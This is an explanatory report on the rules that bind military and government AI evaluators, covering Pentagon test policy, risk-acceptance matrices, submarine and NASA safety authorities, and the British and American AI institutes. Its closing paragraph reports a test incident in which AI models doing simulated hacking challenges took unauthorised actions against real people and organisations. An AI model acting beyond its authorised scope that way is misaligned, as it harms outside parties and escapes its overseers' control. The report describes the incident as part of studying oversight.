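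Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone equipment, signed on 28 September 2026, puts a different burden on individuals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out its terms. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. When tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials must give interim approval while the longer paperwork continues.

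This reverses German remonstration by requiring the person who says no, rather than the superior, to put their name on the decision. A confident reviewer may like having the objection on record, but a junior one may find it easier to approve. The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems, so it would not apply to the evaluator's model.

### The two job descriptions

The Defense Cyber Workforce Framework, the department's catalogue of technical jobs, contains the closest thing to an official definition of AI safety work. Two of its work roles are relevant.

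Role 733, the AI Risk and Ethics Specialist, assesses the technical and social risks of an AI system from design or purchase through to use. The specialist also educates developers, helps plan how to reduce risks, and passes on lessons from failures. Role 672, the AI Test and Evaluation Specialist, is closer to the invented evaluator's job. This specialist plans trials, tests whether a system is effective, secure and robust, examines how people use it, and reports defects and possible solutions to those in charge.

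To qualify for these roles, staff first need an approved degree, course or certificate, and then have to show on the job that they can do the work. After that they must complete at least 20 hours of professional development a year. The department decides which credentials count, and its components check that staff have them. Someone who fails to qualify can lose the post but may do the same work elsewhere, because the qualification is not a licence.

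Neither role includes a veto or a duty to anyone outside the department. Both specialists have done their jobs as the framework describes them even if leadership ignores them. The role descriptions are most useful when a superior tries to keep bad results out of a report, because the evaluator can point out that reporting defects is a listed task.

The department has been slow to apply even this modest definition. In August 2024 it told GAO that it would assign codes to its AI jobs by September 2026, so that it could count and manage the people in them, but that it needed more money to finish. A year later it had sent GAO no further information.

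### What became of the responsible AI unit

An evaluator who is unsure about the principles should be able to ask the Responsible AI Division, part of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers", so its role always went beyond oversight.

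The unit still exists but is very small. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort from the 2022 plan remained incomplete. A working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, resumed only in August 2025 and still had no charter. While it was not meeting, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought closer collaboration could have eased.

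The department agreed to write a charter and deal with the staffing shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

The reorganisation also changed whom the AI office reports to. Until August 2025 its chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, comes under the under secretary for research and engineering, who also sets up the Barrier Removal Board and whose job under the January strategy is to deliver AI quickly. So when the responsible AI staff want to keep a requirement that the board wants to drop, both sides work for the same official. That official may still side with the responsible AI staff, but they no longer have a separate route to the top of the department.

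### Britain's JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence puts more of its AI policy into one document, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. It is a directive to the ministry's own staff and the armed forces, and it binds suppliers only through their contracts.

JSP 936 builds on five ethical principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It is more specific than the American principles about who must act on them. Each of the ministry's main organisations appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how its projects apply the principles. Projects must also identify who owns their risks. Teams must assess a project's ethical risks and revisit the assessment as the system develops. More serious risks need approval from more senior people, and the most serious cases can go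 to ministers.

If the ethical risk assessment treats the model as reliable in all weathers, these arrangements let a British evaluator take the fog results to the project team, ask for a correction, and tell the senior officer if the team refuses. An official who then ignored the new evidence would be a named person with a written duty. The policy does not entitle the evaluator to withhold a signature once the right person has considered the evidence and approved the risk. Protection for raising the matter comes mainly from the Civil Service Code and employment law. A British captain has far fewer options, because the code does not cover the armed forces.

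The ministry also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members include academics and people from industry. It can question officials, discuss difficult cases and advise on policy, but it has no decision-making powers, so it cannot approve or reject a weapon or overrule the evaluator's superior, even if it agrees with the evaluator. *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee's December 2023 report on AI in weapon systems, recommended that the panel examine how the principles work in armed conflict and urged the ministry to publish the panel's membership, agendas and minutes. Publication would make unwelcome advice harder to ignore, although the ministry could still reject it.

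### France and China

France's Defence Ethics Committee, which the armed forces minister set up in 2020, has a similar advisory role. In a 2021 opinion, it rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomy if they stay under human command. The opinion is guidance for ministers on which weapons France should have. The public documents contain little about what a French tester must do when a weapon performs badly, and they cannot show whether internal test rules are stricter.

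Much less is public about China. In a 2021 position paper for UN talks on conventional weapons, the Chinese government called for human control over military AI. The paper addressed states and set no duties for testers. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party, and under Article 421 of the criminal law, a soldier whose wartime disobedience harms an operation faces three to ten years in prison. These documents don't show how Chinese testers handle a poor result. Testers may have detailed technical standards that foreigners never see, but it would be a guess to say they protect someone who resists a commander.

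### How the rules compare

All the American and British rules apply to the departments' own staff whether or not the staff agree to them, so they pass that test. They apply to company engineers mostly through the contract. The table shows how each rule does on the other three tests and who can change it.

| Rule | Who has the main duty | Could a specialist breach it? | Penalty | Protection for complying | Who can waive or rewrite it |
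|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 principles and 2021 tenets | The department | Rarely, as the terms are too general | Unlikely | Weak | Secretary of Defense |
| Directive 3000.09 | Programmes, senior officials, commanders | Seldom | Possible | Some for civil servants, if the breach would be their own | Secretary; the Deputy Secretary can waive senior approvals |
| January 2026 memorandum | Offices and project leaders | Seldom | Pressure on careers and budgets | None for a cautious tester | Secretary |
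| Memorandum 11 | Commanders and agency heads | Hardly ever | None specified | None of its own | President |
| AI software instruction | Developers and their teams | Yes | Ordinary discipline | Some for civil servants | Chief information officer |
| Work roles 672 and 733 | The person in the post | Partly | Poor appraisal or loss of the post | None of their own | The department |
| JSP 936 | Named officers and project teams | Partly | Ordinary discipline | Civil Service Code and employment law | Ministry of Defence |

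The penalties are less certain than they appear in the table. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, prosecutors may be unable to use Article 92(1) to enforce regulations that offer only general guidelines or advice. The 2020 principles and much of Directive 3000.09 probably fall into that category. A captain who signed the weak statement would therefore face little risk of punishment under these rules.

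The waiver board is another weakness in the American rules. As the January memorandum is worded, the board could waive requirements in the software instruction as well as in Directive 3000.09. It could not waive a statute, and a department board presumably could not override the president's memorandum.

A poor-visibility threshold in the programme's own requirements or test plan would help the evaluator more than any of these documents. The general rules leave that figure to the programme, and preparing test plans is part of the tester's job under role 672. The evaluator therefore has the best chance of getting a rule to rely on months before the argument over the signature, while the plan is still a draft and asking for a threshold does not yet delay anyone.

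## Can a safety specialist stop a system that a commander wants to use?

In most programmes, a safety specialist cannot stop a system that a commander wants to use. The specialist rates the hazard, and a more senior official decides whether to accept the risk. But the rating determines how senior that official must be, which gives the specialist some influence. A few organisations, usually after a fatal accident, have given specialists the power to withhold approval.

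### Rating a hazard and accepting a risk

American weapons programmes use the military standard MIL-STD-882E, first issued as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the September 2023 amended version as the current edition. Slides published in 2024 by NDIA, a defence industry association, list 62 gaps that reviewers had found in the standard and describe a plan to write a successor if senior officials approved.

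Engineers list the ways a system could cause accidental harm, rate each one, and try to reduce it, preferably by changing the design. If a hazard remains, a named official must formally accept the risk of using the system before anyone is exposed to that hazard. This decision is called risk acceptance.

The standard sets no upper limit on the risk that can be accepted. It defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under this definition, a specialist who calls a risk unacceptable is only predicting that the authority will not accept it.

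It makes sense to separate the evaluator's findings from the decision to use a system, because troops may die for lack of a system as well as because of its faults, and a tester sees only the faults. The separation also helps an evaluator whose superior wants a signature. "Fit for use" combines a finding about the model with a decision to accept its failures in fog. The evaluator can offer to sign the finding and point out that the decision belongs to somebody else.

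### The fog hazard in the matrix

Suppose the model marks a civilian lorry as military in fog, the operator believes it, and a strike kills the driver. The standard has four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic, and any hazard that could cause a death is catastrophic, so there is little room to dispute the severity.

Probability is much easier to dispute. The table shows how it affects a catastrophic hazard. The acceptance ranks come from the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020).

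| Probability over the life of one item | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | Component acquisition executive |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | Component acquisition executive |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Component acquisition executive |
| Remote: unlikely, but possible | Serious | Program executive officer level |
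| Improbable: so unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Medium | Programme manager |

A component acquisition executive is in charge of buying equipment for a whole service. An older U.S. Navy instruction makes an assistant secretary responsible for accepting high risks. A program executive officer oversees a group of programmes, and a programme manager usually runs one. For high and serious risks, a representative of the system's users must also agree.

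If the evaluator rates the fog hazard "occasional", someone near the top of the service must sign. If the rating changes to "remote", an official one level down can sign, even though the model performs just as badly in fog. If the rating is "improbable", the programme manager can sign, and the lead systems engineer, who applies the standard, works for that manager.

Small changes in the assumptions can move the rating. In the standard's example figures, "occasional" means a chance between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and "remote" means anything from there down to one in a million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one copy of the system will mark civilian vehicles as military ten times over its life. If the operator misses one in 50 of these errors, and one miss in 100 leads to a fatal strike, the chance of a death is:

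10 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1/500

That probability is "occasional". If the operator is assumed to miss only one error in 200, it falls to 1/2,000, which is "remote". A superior who wanted a more junior signatory could therefore assume a more reliable operator without changing the test results, even though Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe pressure on operators not to challenge the AI's output.

The evaluator's few fog trials cannot establish whether the "remote" rating is correct. To show with 95% confidence that an error happens in fewer than one trial in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive trials without an error. "Remote" may therefore be a poor judgement without being a provable lie, so the legal protection for refusing to sign a false statement would be hard to use. The evaluator's best defence is to write down the assumptions behind the rating, so that anyone who changes the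 rating has to change those assumptions openly.

### Unfinished tests and other loopholes

The standard has a second method for software, because engineers cannot work out its failure rate from past records as they can for a pump. They combine the severity of the hazard with how much control the software has, and the result determines how much analysis and testing the programme must do.

The evaluator's model informs a critical human decision, so it belongs in the third of five control categories if several independent safeguards back it up. For a catastrophic hazard, the programme must then examine the model's requirements, architecture and design and carry out "in-depth safety-specific testing". If any of that work is unfinished, the risk counts as serious by default. The programme manager must record a decision to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal assessment so that someone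 can accept a serious risk.

This is probably the most useful rule in the standard for the evaluator, who needs to know only that the safety testing is incomplete, not how often the model fails in fog. The superior could reply that the model is merely "influential", the fourth category, which would lower the default to medium and allow the programme manager to sign. If the safeguards don't exist, the evaluator could argue for a stricter category instead.

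A programme can also avoid or soften the standard. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, states that programmes must assess AI hazards this way, but the standard binds a supplier only if the contract calls for it. The January 2026 waiver board could also set aside the engineering instruction, because the instruction is not a statute.

Parts of the department can also adapt the matrix. A May 2026 U.S. Air Force supplement lets the commander of a test complex called AEDC accept high risks without consulting anyone outside it, and relabels serious risks as medium. Higher safety offices learn of a high risk within five working days after the commander accepts it. By contrast, the U.S. Air Force (2023) required another centre to log accepted high and serious risks in a database those offices can see. This makes a bad decision harder to hide but does not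 prevent it.

*Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the 2023 amendment added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction that programmes include requirements for reducing it, but lists no change to the matrix. The evaluator can still argue that killing a lorry driver by mistake is an accident under the standard, which covers unintentional deaths. But the user representative who must agree to a serious risk represents the forces that want the model, and nobody in the process represents civilians.

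### Submarines that cannot sail without a certificate

The US Navy gives its safety specialists much more power over submarines. On 10 April 1963 USS *Thresher* sank during deep-diving tests off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship engineering command, says the likely cause was a series of malfunctions, including a burst seawater pipe in the engine room. The Navy had no proper guide to submarine safety at the time, and it created the SUBSAFE programme in response to the sinking.

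SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose, which *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) gives as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover from a flood. A submarine needs certification before it can operate without restrictions, and certification requires checkable evidence, such as a weld inspection record. An independent technical authority decides which solutions are acceptable, and the programme manager can choose only among those. A manager who is short of time can pick the quickest repair only if the authority accepts it.

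The best evidence for any of the arrangements described here is that the Navy has gone more than 60 years without losing a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. In 2003 testimony to Congress, published by SpaceRef, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan said that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. NAVSEA counts one loss since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified and sank for unknown reasons. Better engineering and training must explain some of the improvement, since the earlier losses include primitive boats from the First World War.

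The programme still depends on honest evidence. For about three decades, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. She pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021 and was sent to prison. The Navy had trusted her figures because it could not repeat every test.

One SUBSAFE rule would suit a targeting model. Work on a certified part of a submarine reopens its certification until the yard has documented and checked the work. The same rule for AI would make a programme retest the model after every retraining, with no argument over whether the change was "substantial". It would be harder to decide what to certify, because engineers know what a sound weld looks like but nobody has set a limit on how often a model may misidentify a lorry in fog.

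### NASA after *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board criticised safety staff's reliance on the shuttle programme for money, and recommended an independent authority to control technical requirements and any waivers of them.

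Congress also looked to the Navy for ideas. *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, given to the House Science Committee, describes the safety culture of Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion.

NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, with funding separate from the programmes they oversee. They must agree before a programme accepts a remaining safety risk, and can take a disagreement up to the agency's administrator. When lives are at risk, the people exposed, or someone who speaks for them, must also consent. The American military standard has a similar rule for soldiers but none for civilians.

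In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because more foam might break off its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. The two men did not appeal, partly because the crew could wait at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

The specialists said no at a formal review and everyone knew it, so Griffin, as head of the agency, had to make the decision himself. Their authority did not let them stop him from launching, and one safe flight does not prove that he was right to do so.

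### Britain after the Nimrod crash

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to show that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. The document had rated a fire in the relevant part of the aircraft as "improbable".

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the accident, found that BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had endorsed the work without properly reading it, which suggests that a second signature does not add safety by itself. Haddon-Cave criticised officials and company staff by name.

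The Ministry of Defence set up an independent aviation regulator in 2010, which became part of a wider Defence Safety Authority in 2015. It also appointed duty holders, senior commanders who are personally responsible for risks to life from the activities they control. A duty holder must reduce these risks as far as is reasonably practicable and stop the activity if they remain intolerable. The regulator can prohibit an activity it considers too dangerous.

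Under the duty holder system, a specialist cannot overrule a commander, but a commander who ignores the specialist is liable for doing so, which may be enough to stop a cautious one. The system can ground a whole fleet. In 2014 the RAF stopped flying its air cadet gliders over airworthiness concerns, and many stayed grounded for years. Withdrawing a targeting model from a unit at war would be far harder. The regulator is also part of the ministry, and its rules were written mainly to deal with accidents to crews and the public, so the evaluator might struggle to apply them to civilians whom the model mistakes for soldiers.

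### Nuclear assessments that nobody may edit

The directors of the American nuclear weapons laboratories have a different kind of independence, which came from the end of nuclear testing rather than from an accident. After the United States stopped underground tests in 1992, it could no longer find defects by exploding a weapon. President Clinton introduced annual assessments of the stockpile in 1995, and Congress later wrote them into law.

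Each year the directors of the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories report on the safety, reliability and performance of US nuclear weapons, and on whether the country needs to resume nuclear tests. The head of US Strategic Command makes a separate assessment. The secretaries of defence and energy may add comments, but under 50 U.S.C. 2525 they must send the reports to the President "without change", and the President must pass them to Congress.

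This law does not let a director withdraw a warhead from service, but it forbids anyone between the director and the President to soften a finding. Under the same rule, the evaluator's superior could still send the model to the unit, but could not move the fog results to an annex first.

Because the assessments are classified, it is hard to judge how well the law works. No director is publicly known to have used one to call for renewed testing, so the assessments may never have included a finding that a president badly wanted to avoid. The directors also run their laboratories under contract to the Energy Department, which has other ways to put pressure on them.

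### How safe is an independent test office?

The Pentagon's nearest equivalent is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Hegseth cut in May 2025. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over the testing of weapons, including the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* notes that the president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director approves operational test plans for major programmes and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major programme cannot go beyond limited production until the director has reported on its tests. After that, the director has no veto, and the secretary can buy the weapon even if the report is damning.

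Hegseth's order did not change these powers but removed most of the people who used them. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that, by GAO's count, 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, were cut to 30, a loss of about three-quarters. Press reports at the time, including Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), gave a lower starting figure, perhaps partly because GAO also counted administrators.

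The cut was also far deeper than elsewhere in the department, which lost about 10% of its total civilian workforce in 2025, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that the office had redundant, "non-statutory" functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The office would keep its core legal duties. His argument has some merit, since the armed services run most of the tests themselves. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's work.

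Critics, including the watchdog group POGO in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, reply that the office can't do its legal duties with so few people. In Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross call the cuts "dangerous". Members of Congress later complained in a letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), that the department had still produced no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026.

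GAO's findings mostly support the critics. Apart from the heavier workloads, the end of contractor support disrupted access to test data for about two months, and staff had less of the secure space needed for classified work. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies. According to the letter, GAO found that the deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. Evaluators need the support of someone of similar rank when they have to tell a general about a system's problems.

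The list of programmes that the office oversees also shrank. An October 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, citing GAO, gives 265 programmes before and 173 after. Breaking Defense instead gives 173 as the number before the order and says the office then removed 90. The letter's figures seem more likely, because taking 90 from 265 leaves 175, which is close to 173. Some removals were harmless, such as cancelled or merged programmes, but the letter notes that the office also removed a new assault aircraft that was among the Army's highest priorities.

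An AI model might never have been on the list. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the list covered only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes using one fast-track route. The office's staff worried that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. If the evaluator's model reached its unit that way, the office would be unlikely to give a second opinion.

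By 31 July 2026 the department had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the August letter. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and for decades the public could read it too. An honest report puts much less pressure on a programme when it is not published.

Congress has tried to repair some of the damage. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. GAO has since asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing. That authority matters because a defence secretary who controls the number of testers can limit testing by cutting staff, and so has little need to suppress their reports.

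### The civilian protection centre

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps the armed forces avoid and investigate civilian harm, lost even more of its staff. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, relying on The Intercept's reporting, says the department cut the center from 40 people to nine in early 2025 and has hired nobody since. Remaining staff said they could not investigate the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed 120 children.

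A defence official defended the department's approach by calling the Maven Smart System, a military AI product built by Palantir, a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Wes Bryant, who used to lead the centre's assessments of civilian harm, replied that the department had kept just enough of the centre to claim to be following the law, and that the centre's work had little or no influence on operations. Warren and nine other Democrats wrote to Hegseth that the cuts made forces more likely to misidentify targets.

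The official could be right that software sometimes protects civilians better than a small office can. A good map of schools and hospitals, updated daily, might prevent strikes that analysts would not have had time to question. But The New Republic quotes no error rates or comparison to support the claim. Someone would also need to investigate Maven's mistakes, and the department has cut most of the people at the centre who could have done so.

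## What binds researchers at government AI institutes?

Researchers at government AI institutes don't report to a military officer, but they can face a request much like the evaluator's. Suppose a researcher tries 12 times to get a new model to help with a chemical weapon and gets useful answers twice. The researcher's superior could ask for a report that calls the model's safeguards adequate, or could accept an honest report and never publish it. Neither the British nor the American institute has a founding statute that would forbid either. The researcher has to rely on scientific integrity policies, ordinary civil service rules and the institute's wish to be believed.

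### Who runs the institutes

Rishi Sunak's government set up Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It sits under the technology secretary's department, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), a Reuters report. Its director is therefore a ministry official, and ministers could rename, merge or close the institute without asking Parliament. They also control its funding, and in October 2026 they promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

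Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that AISI does not approve or ban models. Its researchers can't stop a release, so a superior can mainly interfere with what the institute tells the company, ministers and the public. The institute can also write to the prime minister. Downing Street published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, the day after it was dated.

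The American institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* tasks it with leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These two jobs can conflict, because a foreign regulator would be likely to quote a damning report on an American model.

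CAISSI lost two directors in 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had the first, Collin Burns, removed in April after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) names NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. CAISSI still had no permanent director in November.

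No public evidence connects either departure to a test result. But a director who can lose the post within days is poorly placed to defend a researcher's unwelcome finding. Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST. That would make the centre harder to close, but would protect findings only if the law also covered publication.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and ABC News reports that in August Congress began asking why. There is still no public explanation. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry, while others think that moving closer to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. If the centre had more money but only the White House read its reports, it would be useful to the government but much less useful to everyone else.

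### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump named the leaders of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists four: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who is in charge; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

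None of the four comes from CAISSI. As the under secretary who sets up the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, Michael is the person best placed to waive military test rules, and he now also helps advise on the civilian ones.

The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities. Under its charter, it is to review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, but only to recommend improvements under existing authorities. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will also consult AI companies, public interest groups and religious organisations. The force may only write a report, and nothing announced so far gives it formal command of CAISSI's researchers, but CAISSI's staff now have to consider how another powerful body will read their work.

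### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision of January 2024, and the office is part of the Commission's own staff. It differs from the other two because the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information from companies, evaluate their general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that dislikes a finding therefore cannot simply stop supplying models.

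The Commission can move the office's head to another post, and Article 21a of the Staff Regulations governs when its officials may refuse an order. Article 17a gives them something close to a right to publish. An official who wants to publish on the EU's work must tell the employer first. The employer then has 30 working days to object, and must show that publication could seriously prejudice the EU's interests. If it does not object in that time, the official may publish. The rule does not let officials disclose company secrets, which the AI Act separately protects, so it would suit a paper on test methods better than a report on one company's model.

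The act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can send the office a formal alert about a model they consider dangerous. The office doesn't have to agree with an alert, but its managers cannot stop the panel from writing one.

### Agreements with companies, and jobs with them

AISI and CAISI test unreleased models because companies let them. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that CAISI, the American centre, has made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These build on earlier agreements that the centre renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. A political appointee therefore influenced the terms on which staff get access to the models.

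Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can easily lose early access to models, as they learned in September. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic had released the model without British testing, which it had never done before. The release came a month after AISI had published an embarrassing account of an earlier Mythos model, but the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic was reacting to it. By October AISI again had early access to major American models, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

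Individual researchers must also keep company secrets. In the US, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and a convicted employee must lose their job. This is one of the few rules on institute staff that easily passes the tests for a binding norm. It is definite, applies whether or not staff consent, carries a serious penalty, and doesn't get anyone into trouble with their employer for obeying it. The strongest rule therefore favours silence, with good reason, because no company would hand over an unreleased model if testers could describe its workings to rivals.

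Staff also move between the institutes and the companies. In the US, it is a crime for an official to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. A researcher with shares in an AI company would usually have to sell them, stay out of its evaluation or get a waiver. A researcher who leaves government for a company can never represent it to the government on a specific matter they personally worked on as an official, but may work for the company behind the scenes. Federal secondment rules cover universities and many non-profits but not ordinary companies, so a company researcher normally has to resign to join CAISI.

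British civil servants may need permission before taking an outside job, and the government can attach conditions such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Enforcement is weak once someone has left. Secondees from industry normally accept the Civil Service Code while they are in government, though their old employer may still be paying them. The EU can forbid former officials from taking a job related to their last three years of work, and they must declare new jobs for two years after leaving. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* makes exchanges possible between the two countries' institutes, which raise fewer conflicts of interest than industry secondments because both employers are governments.

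The hardest British case concerns a public appointee rather than a researcher. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him sit out particular decisions.

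### Scientific integrity policies

A scientific integrity policy is a government agency's promise about how its managers will treat researchers' findings. It is the closest thing the institutes have to a check on the chain of command, because it bars managers from interfering with those findings. Managers can still choose the topic, budget and deadline.

Most American scientific integrity policies derive from a 2010 memorandum by John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser. It barred press officers from asking federal scientists to alter their findings. It also allowed scientists to speak publicly about their official work after coordinating with their supervisor and press office. In 2023 the Biden administration asked agencies to strengthen these policies, partly by allowing scientists to express disagreement with an official conclusion.

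A 2008 Commerce Department order on public communications gives NIST's researchers more specific protection. Managers must approve research papers before publication, but they may not base that decision on what the research implies for policy, budgets or management. On its face, this would stop a superior from blocking a paper because it embarrassed the administration. However, the order excludes proprietary information and does not treat a document that also discusses policy as a research communication. An evaluation of an unreleased commercial model may well contain proprietary information, and a superior could say that a report on whether the model's safeguards are good enough discusses policy.

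The Pentagon issued its equivalent, Instruction 3200.20, in 2012. It covers engineers as well as scientists and supports publishing research, subject to the security review that all official defence material needs before release. A civilian evaluator in a defence laboratory could cite the instruction if a superior deleted the fog results or changed the error rate. It would be less useful against the sentence "the programme office considers the model fit for use", because that sentence doesn't change the data.

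### What the "gold standard science" order changed

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed the order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Until agencies wrote new policies, it restored those in force on 19 January 2021, the day before President Biden took office. The 2023 additions on disagreement therefore no longer applied. Instruction 3200.20 was already in place in 2021, so the reset did not remove it. Where an older policy conflicts with the order, the order prevails.

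The order's definition of good science is hard to fault. Under it, research should be reproducible, report error and uncertainty, and treat negative results as valuable. If a superior wanted to leave out the two successful attempts or the small number of trials, a researcher could cite the president's order in objecting.

The dispute is about who enforces it. Each agency head designates a senior appointee, in practice someone in a political post, to oversee complaints about breaches, which can lead to corrections of scientific information and referrals for discipline. Supporters can argue that agencies have sometimes presented worst-case models as forecasts, and that someone accountable to voters should be able to correct that. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter objecting that appointees could use the same power against findings they dislike. The text allows either use, and the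 outcome depends heavily on who holds the post.

Scientific integrity policies are specific enough for a breach to be identified, and they apply to staff whether or not they agreed to them. They are weaker at punishing violations and protecting staff, since the person judging a complaint may work for the official whose conduct prompted it. Because they are policies rather than laws, a president can also replace them quickly, as one has already done.

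British researchers have even less protection. After the government dismissed David Nutt, its chief adviser on drugs, in 2009 for criticising its policy, it published principles under which it should respect the academic freedom of independent scientific advisers. AISI's researchers are staff, not independent advisers, so they have to rely on the Civil Service Code's duties of honesty and on their managers' good sense.

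### When AISI's own tests went wrong

In the summer of 2026, AISI had to decide how much to disclose about a failure in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven AI models attempted simulated hacking challenges. Staff had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the AI companies' filters against hacking. In ten runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

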